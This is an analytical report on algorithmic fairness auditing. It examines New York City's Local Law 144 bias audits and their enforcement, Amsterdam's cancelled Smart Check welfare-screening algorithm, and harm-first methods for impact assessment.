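In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. The auditors have to report how many such applicants there were, but leave them out of the ratios. To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the highest and lowest selection rates each group could have. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are unknown, then

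*s*/(*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. For example, suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 people in group A and 45 of 100 in group B, so the published ratio is 0.9. Another 40 applicants didn't state their race. If all 40 belonged to group B, its selection rate could be from 45/140 to 85/140. Dividing that by group A's 50% gives a ratio between 0.64 and 1.21.

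By this method, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, because the applicants whose group is unknown can't all belong to every group at once. When they instead divided these applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. That is still a worst case, but a reader can't safely treat a published ratio of 0.85 as a pass if many applicants' groups are unknown.

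About 16% of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants. In at least one, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. In another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. Neither result is evidence of how the tool treats real people. More than half of all the audits contained a ratio above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor divides each group's rate by the rate of the most selected group, as the law requires.

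Companies nevertheless made broad claims about their audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group.

### The median-score test

For tools that produce scores, the law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, object that comparing groups only at the median can miss large differences elsewhere in the scores. They work at Holistic AI, a firm that conducts these audits. The invented example below has 100 applicants in each group.

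| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Below the median score | 50 | 50 |
| Above the median but below 80 | 30 | 45 |
| 80 or above | 20 | 5 |
| Impact ratio at the median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Impact ratio if the employer interviews everyone with 80 or above | 1.0 | 0.25 |

Half of each group is above the median, so the published audit shows the groups as equal. But an employer that interviews only people who score 80 or more would choose four times as many from group A as from the other group. An earlier draft of the rule compared average scores, which can hide the same kind of difference.

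Filippi and colleagues also analysed real data from a recruitment company. Ten models had scored 77,460 candidates from 0 to 100, and the company used 50 as its cut-off. For each model, they compared the ratio at the median with the ratio at 50, once by sex and once by ethnicity. The two tests agreed on whether any group fell below 0.8 in 16 of the 20 comparisons. In three, the median test missed a ratio below 0.8 at the cut-off, and in one it flagged a low ratio when no group was below 0.8 at the cut-off. In two of these four disagreements, the median ratio was within 0.002 of 0.8. The median test failed most clearly for candidates of two or more ethnicities, whose ratio was 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cut-off.

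In this company's data, the median test was usually adequate. But its cut-off was in the middle of the scale, and an employer that interviews only the top 5% could get a very different result. Filippi and colleagues propose calculating the ratio at every possible cut-off, then reporting either the average ratio or the share of cut-offs at which it is at least 0.8. When the employer's actual cut-off is known, they would use that instead. Using the actual cut-off seems better for most employers, since it measures what happened to the applicants.

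### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt summarize the review more fully in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, on the blog of DCI, a consultancy that sells these bias audits.

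The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. One company could account for several of these. The 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the department reviewed only employers that had made some effort to comply and could not have caught one that had published no audit.

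The department relied on complaints to find other offenders, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's general helpline. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Even if the helpline worked, the department asks people to name the tool in their complaint, and an applicant whose employer ignored the notice requirement may not know that a tool was used.

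Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the department has this power but rarely uses it. The department also had a formal workbook for checking audits and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it made little use of either.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It was unlikely to find such evidence, since most of the test complaints had failed to reach it and it had not looked for employers that published nothing. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, technical help with reviewing audits, and checks on whether employers repeat the audits each year. It declined to study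 why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that did not depend on complaints, or to investigate all the possible violations the Comptroller had found.

Part of the problem was a lack of money and expertise. In testimony on a Council bill, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection said that it was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that the administration in office when the audit law passed had provided no new resources to fill the gap. The bill became the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which requires a study of how such tools affect city employees but leaves the audit requirements unchanged. In July 2026, the department's rule page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, still listed the 2023 rule.

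The department has since gained money and staff under a new commissioner. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, predicts more aggressive enforcement in general. It is unclear whether this will include bias audits.

### A weak metric, narrow coverage and poor enforcement

Critics who call the law a failure often treat faults that need different remedies as one problem. The median test is a weak metric, and the city could replace it with the impact ratio at each employer's actual cut-off. But an employer that claims to give its tool little weight would still publish nothing.

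A broader definition of coverage in Local Law 144 would require more employers to commission audits, though the audits would still ignore disabled and older applicants unless the city added those groups to the requirements. More inspectors could catch employers that hide an audit or use an auditor with a conflict of interest. But inspectors could do nothing about a tool that rejects most applicants over 50 if the employer had published the required ratios for race and sex, because the employer would have complied with the law.

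The small number of reports that Wright and colleagues found is not enough to tell whether employers were outside the law's coverage or disobeyed it, and it has no bearing on whether impact ratios are a good measure. The 17 possible violations that the Comptroller identified are evidence of poor enforcement by the city, and would be even if the law required an excellent audit.

### Auditors who check more than the ratios

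Some auditors responded to the law's short list of statistics by adding to it. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, describe the "criterion audit" that their firm, BABL AI, has used for Local Law 144. The auditor judges a company against public criteria in three areas:

- For the ratios, the company must describe its data, justify what it counts as a favourable outcome and test whether the gaps are statistically significant.
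- For governance, it must make someone responsible for the risk of bias, give that person or group influence over changes to the product, and prove that they have done the work.
- For risk assessment, it must identify the ways in which the tool could cause bias and evaluate them.

The company does the testing and supplies the evidence. The auditor reviews the documents, interviews staff and may watch someone repeat a calculation, then reports publicly whether the company met each criterion. Lam and colleagues argue that this separation keeps auditors from judging their own tests, though they accept that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping.

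One of their examples shows how the parts can work together. A risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results. Suppose a tool labels 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women a "good match", but 16 of the 20 people on the first page are men. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.0 for the label and 0.25 for appearing on the first page. An auditor who has read the risk assessment would know to ask for the second figure.

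This improves on a table of ratios alone, but a company can have a committee and a risk register and still use a biased tool. The paper explains the method and draws on the firm's experience, but does not test whether criterion audits find more harm than ordinary ones. It also acknowledges that the profession lacks agreed standards. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor had passed tools even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool, so its passes provide little information.

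Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators rerun a small random sample of audits in depth, with the developers and auditors present, to discourage companies from supplying false data. New York requires neither these checks nor the reviews of governance and risk, so an employer that wants to avoid them can hire an auditor who calculates only the ratios.

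## Amsterdam's trial of a welfare algorithm built to be fair

Amsterdam developed Smart Check, an algorithm that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city voluntarily did far more to make it fair than New York's law would require, which is little more than a table of ratios. It tested the model for bias, corrected the bias it found and asked welfare recipients for advice. When the city then tried the corrected model on real applications, the model was biased in the opposite direction, and the city cancelled the project.

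Much of the evidence comes from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the reporters its models and documentation, but European privacy law stopped it from sharing applicants' records. So the reporters sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

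### The task and the model

Caseworkers in Amsterdam review every welfare application and can send suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases, according to figures in *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article reprinted by the Pulitzer Center. Applicants who are cleared may still get their money late.

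The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over this first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find mistakes in a larger share of those cases. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 people spared from debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main aim as preventing the debt people incur when they receive too much welfare and have to pay it back.

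Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. They used an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff could see what raised or lowered a score. Any application that scored above 0.56 went forward for investigation.

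The model flagged applications, but an employee made the final decision. The City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, a machine-translated entry in the public register of algorithms, describes three steps after a flag. One employee checked whether the application deserved an investigation, another investigated, and a third decided on the benefit.

The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. More than half had the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The model therefore learned mostly from people somebody had already found suspicious. The city also admitted that staff could interpret the label subjectively.

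### Four metrics, two verdicts

Lighthouse Reports published four metrics for the first version of the model. Together they are enough to reconstruct the outcomes per 1,000 applicants in each group.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, worth investigating | 209 | 354 |
| Flagged, not worth investigating | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, worth investigating | 261 | 243 |
| Not flagged, not worth investigating | 393 | 226 |
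| Selection rate | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three metrics. It flagged more of them, was more likely to flag those who had done nothing wrong, and wrongly flagged a larger share of the whole group. But it treated Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. An auditor who used Aequitas with limits of 0.8 and 1.25 would have passed the model on the false discovery rate, where the ratio was 0.84, and failed it on the other three metrics.

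Chouldechova's identity helps explain why the false positive rate was 1.70 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch ones. The share of applicants worth investigating was 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones, which contributes a factor of 1.67. The model also flagged a larger share of the non-Dutch applicants who were worth investigating, which contributes a factor of 1.33. Its flags were more often correct for non-Dutch applicants, which narrows the gap by multiplying the ratio by 0.76.

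But these base rates depend on the labels. If caseworkers were too quick to label non-Dutch applicants' files as suspicious, the true difference between the groups was smaller than measured, and some flags counted as correct were mistakes.

### Why the city chose the false positive share

Amsterdam decided to equalise the false positive share because officials wanted to spread the harm of unnecessary investigations evenly across groups. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the predictions.

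*The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the City of Amsterdam's guide for developers, recommends much the same procedure. Developers first consider which groups a system might hurt and how, then use a decision tree from Aequitas to choose a metric. If being flagged could hurt people, and the developer is concerned about everyone in a group regardless of what they did, the tree leads to the false positive share.

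Developers decide at an earlier branch of the same tree whether they trust the labels. Those who don't are directed to counterfactual fairness instead of the false positive share. Counterfactual fairness means that the decision would stay the same if a characteristic such as the applicant's age were different. The handbook says that the labels in most datasets are trustworthy, but it was doubtful whether Smart Check's were.

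The false positive share also has a weakness when base rates differ, because equalizing it can leave blameless people in one group more likely to be flagged. Only about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in the table were blameless. If the city had met its chosen standard by lowering the non-Dutch share to the Dutch figure of 13.7%, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a blameless Dutch applicant. This matters less when few people in either group have made a mistake, because the false positive share and the false positive rate are then almost the same.

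### Reweighting the training data

Before the live pilot, the city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Specialists re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

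The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they replace people with a model. The caseworkers' errors showed the opposite pattern, affecting women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data by nationality:

1. They sorted past cases into four sets, according to whether the person had a Western nationality and whether the case had the label "investigation worthy".
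2. They gave more weight to Western cases with the label and to non-Western cases without it.
3. They gave less weight to non-Western cases with the label and to Western cases without it.
4. They trained the model again, so that it paid more for mistakes on the heavier cases.

Suppose the data contain 100 people from each group, and 40 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western cases have the label. The standard version of the method gives each labelled Western case a weight of 1.25 and each labelled non-Western case a weight of 0.83, so both sets count as 50 cases. It swaps these weights for the unlabelled cases. This doesn't correct any wrong labels, but it makes nationality and the label unrelated in the weighted data. The model is then less likely to treat an input such as the number of addresses as suspicious merely because it is more common among non-Western applicants.

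In the city's tests, reweighting made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city had not tried to correct any other gap, and men were as likely to be wrongly flagged as before.

Two other gaps grew. The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened substantially. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap widened too. The city did not know about the gap for parents because its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

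### Gaps can shrink together

Lighthouse Reports compares these results to a game of whack-a-mole and calls them mathematically guaranteed. The impossibility theorem rules out only exact equality when base rates differ, so Lighthouse Reports is wrong to say that reducing the gap on one metric must always increase it on another.

Smart Check's figures provide a counterexample. Suppose better information had let the city correct half of the first model's wrong flags and half of its missed cases in each group.

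| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants | First model | Half of all errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18.5 points | 15.6 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 9.0 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 1.1 points |
| Miss rate | 14.8 points | 7.4 points |

Every gap in the table shrinks, although the base rates are still 47% and 60%. Even without better information, the city could have cancelled a random third of the flags on non-Dutch applicants. The gap in false positive rates would have fallen to 3.4 points and the gap in selection rates to 0.8, while the false discovery rates stayed the same. (The model would also have missed more cases in that group, and a lottery by nationality would be hard to defend.)

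Reweighting gives a model no new information about applicants, so some trade-off was likely. But the losses on false discovery rates and among parents resulted from this particular correction, and the developers could have looked for a version that avoided them.

### The live pilot

The city then used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The table compares the direction of the errors at each stage.

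| | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch people wrongly flagged more often | Women wrongly flagged more often |
| First model | Non-Dutch people 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged | Men 14% more likely |
| Reweighted model in testing | Almost equal | Men still more likely |
| Reweighted model in the pilot | Dutch people more likely | Women 22% more likely |

The model also failed at its main task of reducing the number of investigations. The number rose, and the applications it flagged were hardly more likely to deserve investigation than those caseworkers used to choose.

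The City of Amsterdam assessed the trial more favourably than Lighthouse Reports did. In a project overview, the city writes that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, that false positives decreased and that the bias analysis was inconclusive, but it gives no figures. Lighthouse Reports' account is better supported because it is based on totals the city supplied.

The reporters could not inspect the individual records behind these totals and had to trust the officials who ran the tests, though they saw no sign of manipulation. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding would explain, but led to the same broad conclusions. Because the totals cover one characteristic at a time, they can't show how the model treated groups such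 as non-Western women.

Sources disagree about the pilot's dates. Lighthouse Reports places it between June and August 2023, the city's overview between April and August, and the register entry between April and July. The Pulitzer Center gives March as the planned start. Most accounts say the city announced the end of the pilot in November 2023, but "The Limits of Ethical AI" says the city shelved the project in the fall of 2024.

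### Why the correction did not last

The threshold is the most likely reason for the extra investigations. About half the cases in the model's training data were worth investigating, so a score of 0.56 meant slightly better than even odds in that data. Suppose that only 7% of ordinary applications are worth investigating, and that suspicious and innocent applications otherwise look the same as in the training data. By Bayes' rule, the odds behind the score (0.56/0.44, or about 1.27) must then be multiplied by 0.07/0.93, which gives odds of about 0.10, or a probability of about 9%. The city would have needed a threshold of about 0.93 to select applications with at least an even chance of being worth investigating.

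The 7% is only the share that caseworkers flagged, and nobody knows the true figure. But the calculation shows how a threshold that suits past investigations can be far too low for applicants in general. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it, but considers the reversal of the bias harder to explain. A higher threshold would have flagged a different set of people, and the gaps between groups could have grown or shrunk.

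A shift in the population may explain part of the reversal. The developers balanced nationality and labels among people the city had already investigated. The 15 inputs may be related to nationality differently among all applicants, so a correction that was right for the investigated group could be too strong for applicants as a whole. The 2023 applicants may also have differed from those of 2021 and 2022.

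Subjective labels could distort both the model and the audit. If staff are quicker to confirm a suspicion about a non-Dutch applicant, fewer flags on non-Dutch people will count as mistakes, and almost any screening method will seem biased against Dutch applicants. This would fit the results for both the caseworkers and the pilot, but it would not by itself explain why the first model showed the opposite pattern. The city's totals can't show whether this happened, because they rely on the same staff judgements.

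Chance might also explain at least the difference between men and women. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%. That difference gives a *z* of about 1.4, below the usual cut-off of 1.96. If the model wrongly flagged 25% of the men, the same relative gap would give a *z* of about 2.5, which chance would not easily explain. For a given relative gap, more wrong flags would therefore be stronger evidence of bias. Chance could also have affected the near-equality that the city found in testing.

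The pilot's design made these explanations hard to separate. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could not compare the two. The steps in the register entry suggest that staff checked the model's flags but did not screen all the applications independently. If caseworkers had screened a random half of the applications without seeing the model's scores, the city could have told whether the applicants had changed or the model was at fault.

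### What welfare recipients objected to

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, had opposed the project long before the pilot. City staff first presented Smart Check to it in late 2021. After two more meetings, the council advised in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. The city's overview lists three objections:

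- The model used inputs such as year of birth, and the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud.
- The city would process a great deal of personal data to find a small number of irregularities. The council put fraud at about 3% of applications and called the method disproportionate.
- The city was using algorithms on its citizens' data without enough transparency or democratic control.

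The city dealt with the first objection by removing age and other inputs that might discriminate. In response to the second, it took more care to show that it was using the data responsibly. It also entered Smart Check in the public register and gave reporters unusual access, which made the system more transparent. But it did not accept the advice to stop. The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, and one member, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking for its approval.

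Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group after earlier scandals. The members also had practical reasons for their distrust. A Dutch childcare benefits algorithm had helped produce tens of thousands of false fraud accusations, and Rotterdam's welfare model had been found to be biased. Their distrust was not unusual either. A study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* found that people who don't receive benefits overestimate how much recipients trust AI, and that a hypothetical right of appeal raised recipients' trust only slightly.

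Changing the inputs could not answer the objection about proportionality, because a model with equal false positive shares still puts every applicant's data through a fraud check. The recipients wanted the city to deal with other problems. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, and other advocates pointed to benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, constant demands for documents and the city's distrust of claimants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

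De Zwart also warned that reweighting by migration background could leave the algorithm unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes. In November 2023 he recommended ending the project. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown that it needed the algorithm enough to justify this risk.

### Stopping the project

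Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot that month because the city could not be sure it would prevent unintended discrimination. De Koning and some colleagues wanted about another year to test and improve the model. The elected council supported the alderman's decision the following April.

In *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, an October 2023 letter to the local audit office, the City of Amsterdam accepted advice to discuss with the elected council how far it could and should rule out bias. The city also argued that a well-designed algorithm can be more objective than a caseworker, and welcomed the auditors' finding that its rules for algorithms sufficiently covered 49 of 61 relevant risks. The letter doesn't mention Smart Check, but weeks later the alderman had to decide on it without an agreed standard for how far to rule out bias.

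The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use. But it still describes the model as treating groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and as better than staff at choosing applications. This was a fair summary of the tests before the pilot, but the pilot contradicted it. A resident who relied on the register would learn that the model had passed its bias analysis, but not that the pilot had reversed the result.

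One reading of the episode is that the checks failed. The city spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte, and got approval from Deloitte and its own data protection officer. The corrected model passed its bias test, but that result did not hold for the applicants the test was meant to protect. Officials overruled the one group that advised them to stop, and people then faced unnecessary investigations. De Zwart concluded that the city had used every tool of responsible AI on a fundamentally bad idea.

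The other reading is that the checks worked, because the city kept measuring after launch and stopped when the results were bad. It limited the trial to a few months, compared the model with its caseworkers beforehand, and let outsiders examine the evidence. If the city had relied only on the test before launch, Smart Check might still be screening every application.

Each reading is right about a different check. The test before launch gave false assurance about how the algorithm would perform in live use, while monitoring during the pilot revealed both the new gaps and the extra investigations. Monitoring could not show whether the city should score welfare applicants at all, which the Participation Council had disputed from the start.

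After the city cancelled the model, applications went back to caseworkers, who by the city's own analysis wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that going back to the old process was also a decision, and that this process had its own biases. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

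## How an assessment that starts from harm works

Amsterdam spent about two years designing Smart Check before it asked welfare recipients for their views. A harm-first assessment would have started with that conversation, because assessors identify who may be hurt and how before they choose measurements and remedies.

Researchers, regulators and safety engineers have worked out different parts of the procedure, which fit together in this order:

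1. Name the people the system could affect.
2. Learn from them what could hurt them.
3. Trace how the system and the institution would cause each harm.
4. Decide whether to build the system at all.
5. Choose measures that would detect each harm.
6. Set limits, and remedies for people who are hurt.
7. Monitor complaints and outcomes once the system is in use.

The invented benefits office is the example throughout. It receives 2,000 applications in ten weeks, and its tool flags 450 of them as likely to contain a mistake. The office plans to withhold payment on every flagged application until an investigator clears it.

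### Who could be hurt, and how

The office's records list its applicants, but the plan could also affect the children and partners who share their income, the caseworkers, and people who are entitled to benefits but haven't applied. None of these other people appear in a table of flags and mistakes.

The office then asks people what could go wrong. A cleaner with three employers explains that her payslips arrive at different times and one missed payment would put her behind with the rent. A volunteer at an advice centre says people who hear about the investigations decide not to apply. Staff would have struggled to find either problem in the data.

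In a participatory impact assessment, affected people help to decide which harms count and what to do about them. How much power they have varies. An office can hold one meeting and simply record it, or it can let a panel of claimants delay the launch. Amsterdam's Participation Council could only advise. A panel also misses some affected people, since those who are too frightened to apply for benefits are unlikely to volunteer, so the office would need to reach them through someone they trust.

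A taxonomy of harms can prompt questions that nobody raised at the meeting. Shelby and colleagues published one in 2023 with five types of harm, which Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, used to classify measures of AI ethics. (A review of language-model benchmarks has the same main title but is a different paper.)

| Type of harm | Meaning | In the benefits office |
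|---|---|---|
| Allocative | Someone loses money or an opportunity | A family goes weeks without income |
| Quality of service | The system works less well for some groups | The tool is wrong more often about people with several employers |
| Representational | The system reinforces an unjust ranking of social groups | Staff come to see people from group B as likely cheats |
| Interpersonal | The system damages relationships, privacy, personal control or well-being | An investigator questions an applicant's former partner |
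| Social system | The system does damage across society | People entitled to benefits are afraid to apply |

The types overlap, and the taxonomy doesn't indicate how likely or how serious a harm is. An assessor could also overlook the hours people spend collecting documents, because the taxonomy has no specific heading for them.

### How the harm would come about

Hazard analysis is a method from safety engineering for working out how each harm would happen. Rismani and colleagues explain its main terms, drawing largely on the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. An attribute is an observable property of a system or one of its parts, and a criterion is the limit the attribute should stay within. A hazard is a condition in which an attribute has gone outside its limit, so that harm could follow. Harm is what people experience as a result of the hazard.

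In the benefits office, one attribute is how long a flagged applicant waits for money, and the criterion might be at most two weeks. A five-week wait is then a hazard. The harm occurs if the wait leaves a family unable to pay its rent, which might not happen to a family with savings.

A five-week wait could arise if the tool flags 45 claims a week and the investigators can finish only 30. The backlog would grow by 15 claims a week and reach 150 after ten weeks, which is five weeks' work. The tool and the investigators would both be performing as planned, and the harm would come from how the office had combined them. Because harm can arise this way, safety engineers treat safety as a property of the whole system. If the office dismissed half its investigators, waits would grow much longer, but every fairness metric calculated on the tool's flags would stay the same.

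The analysis also shows that the office could intervene by hiring investigators, flagging fewer claims or continuing to pay people while they wait. Hazard analysis is harder to use for people's fear of applying, which can spread by rumour and has no obvious safe limit.

### Whether to build it

*AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for a system that is still only an idea. A team compares the performance the system would need to be useful and safe with the performance it could realistically reach, given the data and the difficulty of the task. If the required performance is higher, the idea has a mismatch. Speech recognition that makes some errors is good enough for voicemail, because the listener can usually work out the meaning, but not for a court transcript, where exact words matter.

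Saxena and colleagues developed the method from 774 cases, made up of 261 cases of harm, 64 widely used applications and 449 industry case studies. They rated each case by the expertise its task requires and the performance it needs, then looked for other causes of a mismatch, such as poor data. They produced seven matrices that plot these factors against each other and mark the risky combinations. They left out deliberate misuse, so the method wouldn't warn the office about an official who used flags to harass people. Many of the harm cases came from public incident databases, which can't include harms that nobody reported.

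Suppose the benefits office and a panel of claimants agree that stopping someone's income is acceptable only if at least 95% of flags are correct. In the original figures, 270 of the 450 flags (60%) are correct. The office should drop this plan unless it has good reason to expect a far better tool.

The office could also change what happens after a flag, so that a less accurate tool is good enough. It might keep paying flagged applicants for four weeks and stop only if their documents are still missing. For most blameless people, a wrong flag would then mean some paperwork but no lost income, and the panel might accept a tool that is right 60% of the time. Or the office could try a clearer form, which flags nobody. Suppose it tries the form first, finds that the number of mistakes barely falls, and decides to test the tool with the four-week rule.

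Saxena and colleagues say this question gets too little attention because most responsible AI methods try to fix or document a system that someone has already decided to build.

### What a false positive rate detects

Suppose the office also raises group B's threshold until the false positive rate is 7.5% in both groups. It then wrongly flags 60 of the 800 blameless applicants in group A and 45 of the 600 in group B. That removes one inequality, but most of the harms on the office's list need a different measure.

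| Harm | Does the false positive rate detect it? | A measure that could |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary investigation | Yes, but not how intrusive it was | The false positive rate, plus interviews with applicants |
| Weeks without income | No, because a day's delay counts the same as ten weeks | Weeks of lost income per 100 blameless applicants |
| Debt from a mistake the tool missed | No, because it covers only people without mistakes | Repayments the office later demands |
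| Effects on children | No, because children aren't applicants | Follow-up interviews with families |
| Fear of applying | No, and the rate can fall as fear spreads | A survey of entitled people who haven't applied |

More people in group B need documents from several employers, so suppose a wrongly flagged person loses an average of one week's income in group A and three weeks' in group B. Group A loses 60 weeks' income in total, or 7.5 for every 100 blameless applicants. Group B loses 135 weeks' income, or 22.5 for every 100. Blameless applicants in group B therefore lose three times as many weeks' income, on average, although the false positive rates are identical.

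The rate can look better because people are afraid to apply. If 15 of the 45 people wrongly flagged in group B don't apply the next year, and nothing else changes, the tool wrongly flags 30 of 585 blameless applicants. The rate drops from 7.5% to 5.1%, so group B appears to be treated better than group A, even though 15 people may be going without money they are entitled to.

### What existing measures cover

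An assessor who looks for existing measures will find many for some harms and almost none for others. From 257 computing research papers, Rismani and colleagues extracted 791 measures of whether AI systems meet 11 ethical principles, including fairness, privacy and dignity. They found the papers by searching two large databases for work published from 2017 to August 2023, then adding others from citations and experts' suggestions. For each measure, they recorded the part of the system it applied to, the attribute it measured, and the hazard and harm it related to.

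Nearly half the measures, 367, concerned fairness. Of these, 87.5% examined the model or its output, and 95.6% concerned allocative, representational or quality-of-service harms. Across all 791 measures, the harms divided as follows:

| Type of harm | Measures |
|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 231 |
| Social system | 205 |
| Allocative | 198 |
| Representational | 104 |
| Quality of service | 53 |

All 205 measures of social-system harm concerned either environmental damage or a lack of understandable information about the system. None concerned cultural, political or socio-economic harm, so the benefits office would have to devise its own measure of people's fear of applying.

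The review found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced. One measure, for instance, counts how often a language model completes sentences with offensive words. The count detects a hazard but doesn't show what happened to anyone who read the words.

Only 213 of the measures, or 27%, came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers behind those measures discussed what limit would be suitable. None of the papers explained how its measure could support long-term monitoring, though a few tracked energy use or emissions over time. Another 137 measures relied on people's perceptions, such as how much control they felt they had. Rismani and colleagues found it hard to tell which harms these measures detect, but warned that ignoring them could miss signs of harm.

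The classification involved judgement because many measures could fit several types of harm. The team usually followed the original paper's description. Two researchers coded the first 100 measures independently, and the lead author then coded most of the rest. Google funded the work and employs two of its authors. The search covered computing research, so it could have missed studies in medicine or social policy that followed people afterwards. The paper is good evidence of what computer scientists had proposed by 2023, but not of what auditors use today.

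### Why each metric needs a reason

An office that starts from harm still needs metrics, such as weeks of lost income. In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) argue that assessors have to justify every metric they use in an impact assessment. Assessors can't avoid choosing by reporting every metric. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp compare using a badly chosen metric to greenwashing, in which a company publishes only the environmental figures that make it look good.

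They propose justifying a metric in two stages. The first chooses an interpretation, or "conception", of a concept such as fairness by asking what people need the concept for in that setting. The second turns that conception into something measurable. The benefits office might decide that fairness means its checks should not burden blameless people in one group more than those in another. It would then measure weeks of lost income per blameless applicant. If it decides that fairness means everyone entitled to help receives it, it should measure the share of entitled people who get paid. Both conceptions are reasonable, and they could favour different policies.

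Buijsman and Veluwenkamp also consider dropping fairness metrics and measuring people's finances directly. They would keep the metrics, partly because developers already have methods for training models to meet them, and partly because a metric can separate the effect of the algorithm's decisions from everything else that affects a person's finances. They use Liu and colleagues' lending model to show why the choice of metric matters, and suggest that equal false positive rates would avoid the harm that equal approval rates can cause. But in that model, another rule based on error rates could also leave the disadvantaged group worse off, so a bank would need to check the effect of whichever metric it chose.

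The two stages make an assessor's reasons visible, so a claimant could challenge those reasons. The stages can't settle a disagreement about which conception of fairness is right, so someone still needs the authority to decide.

### Limits, remedies and monitoring

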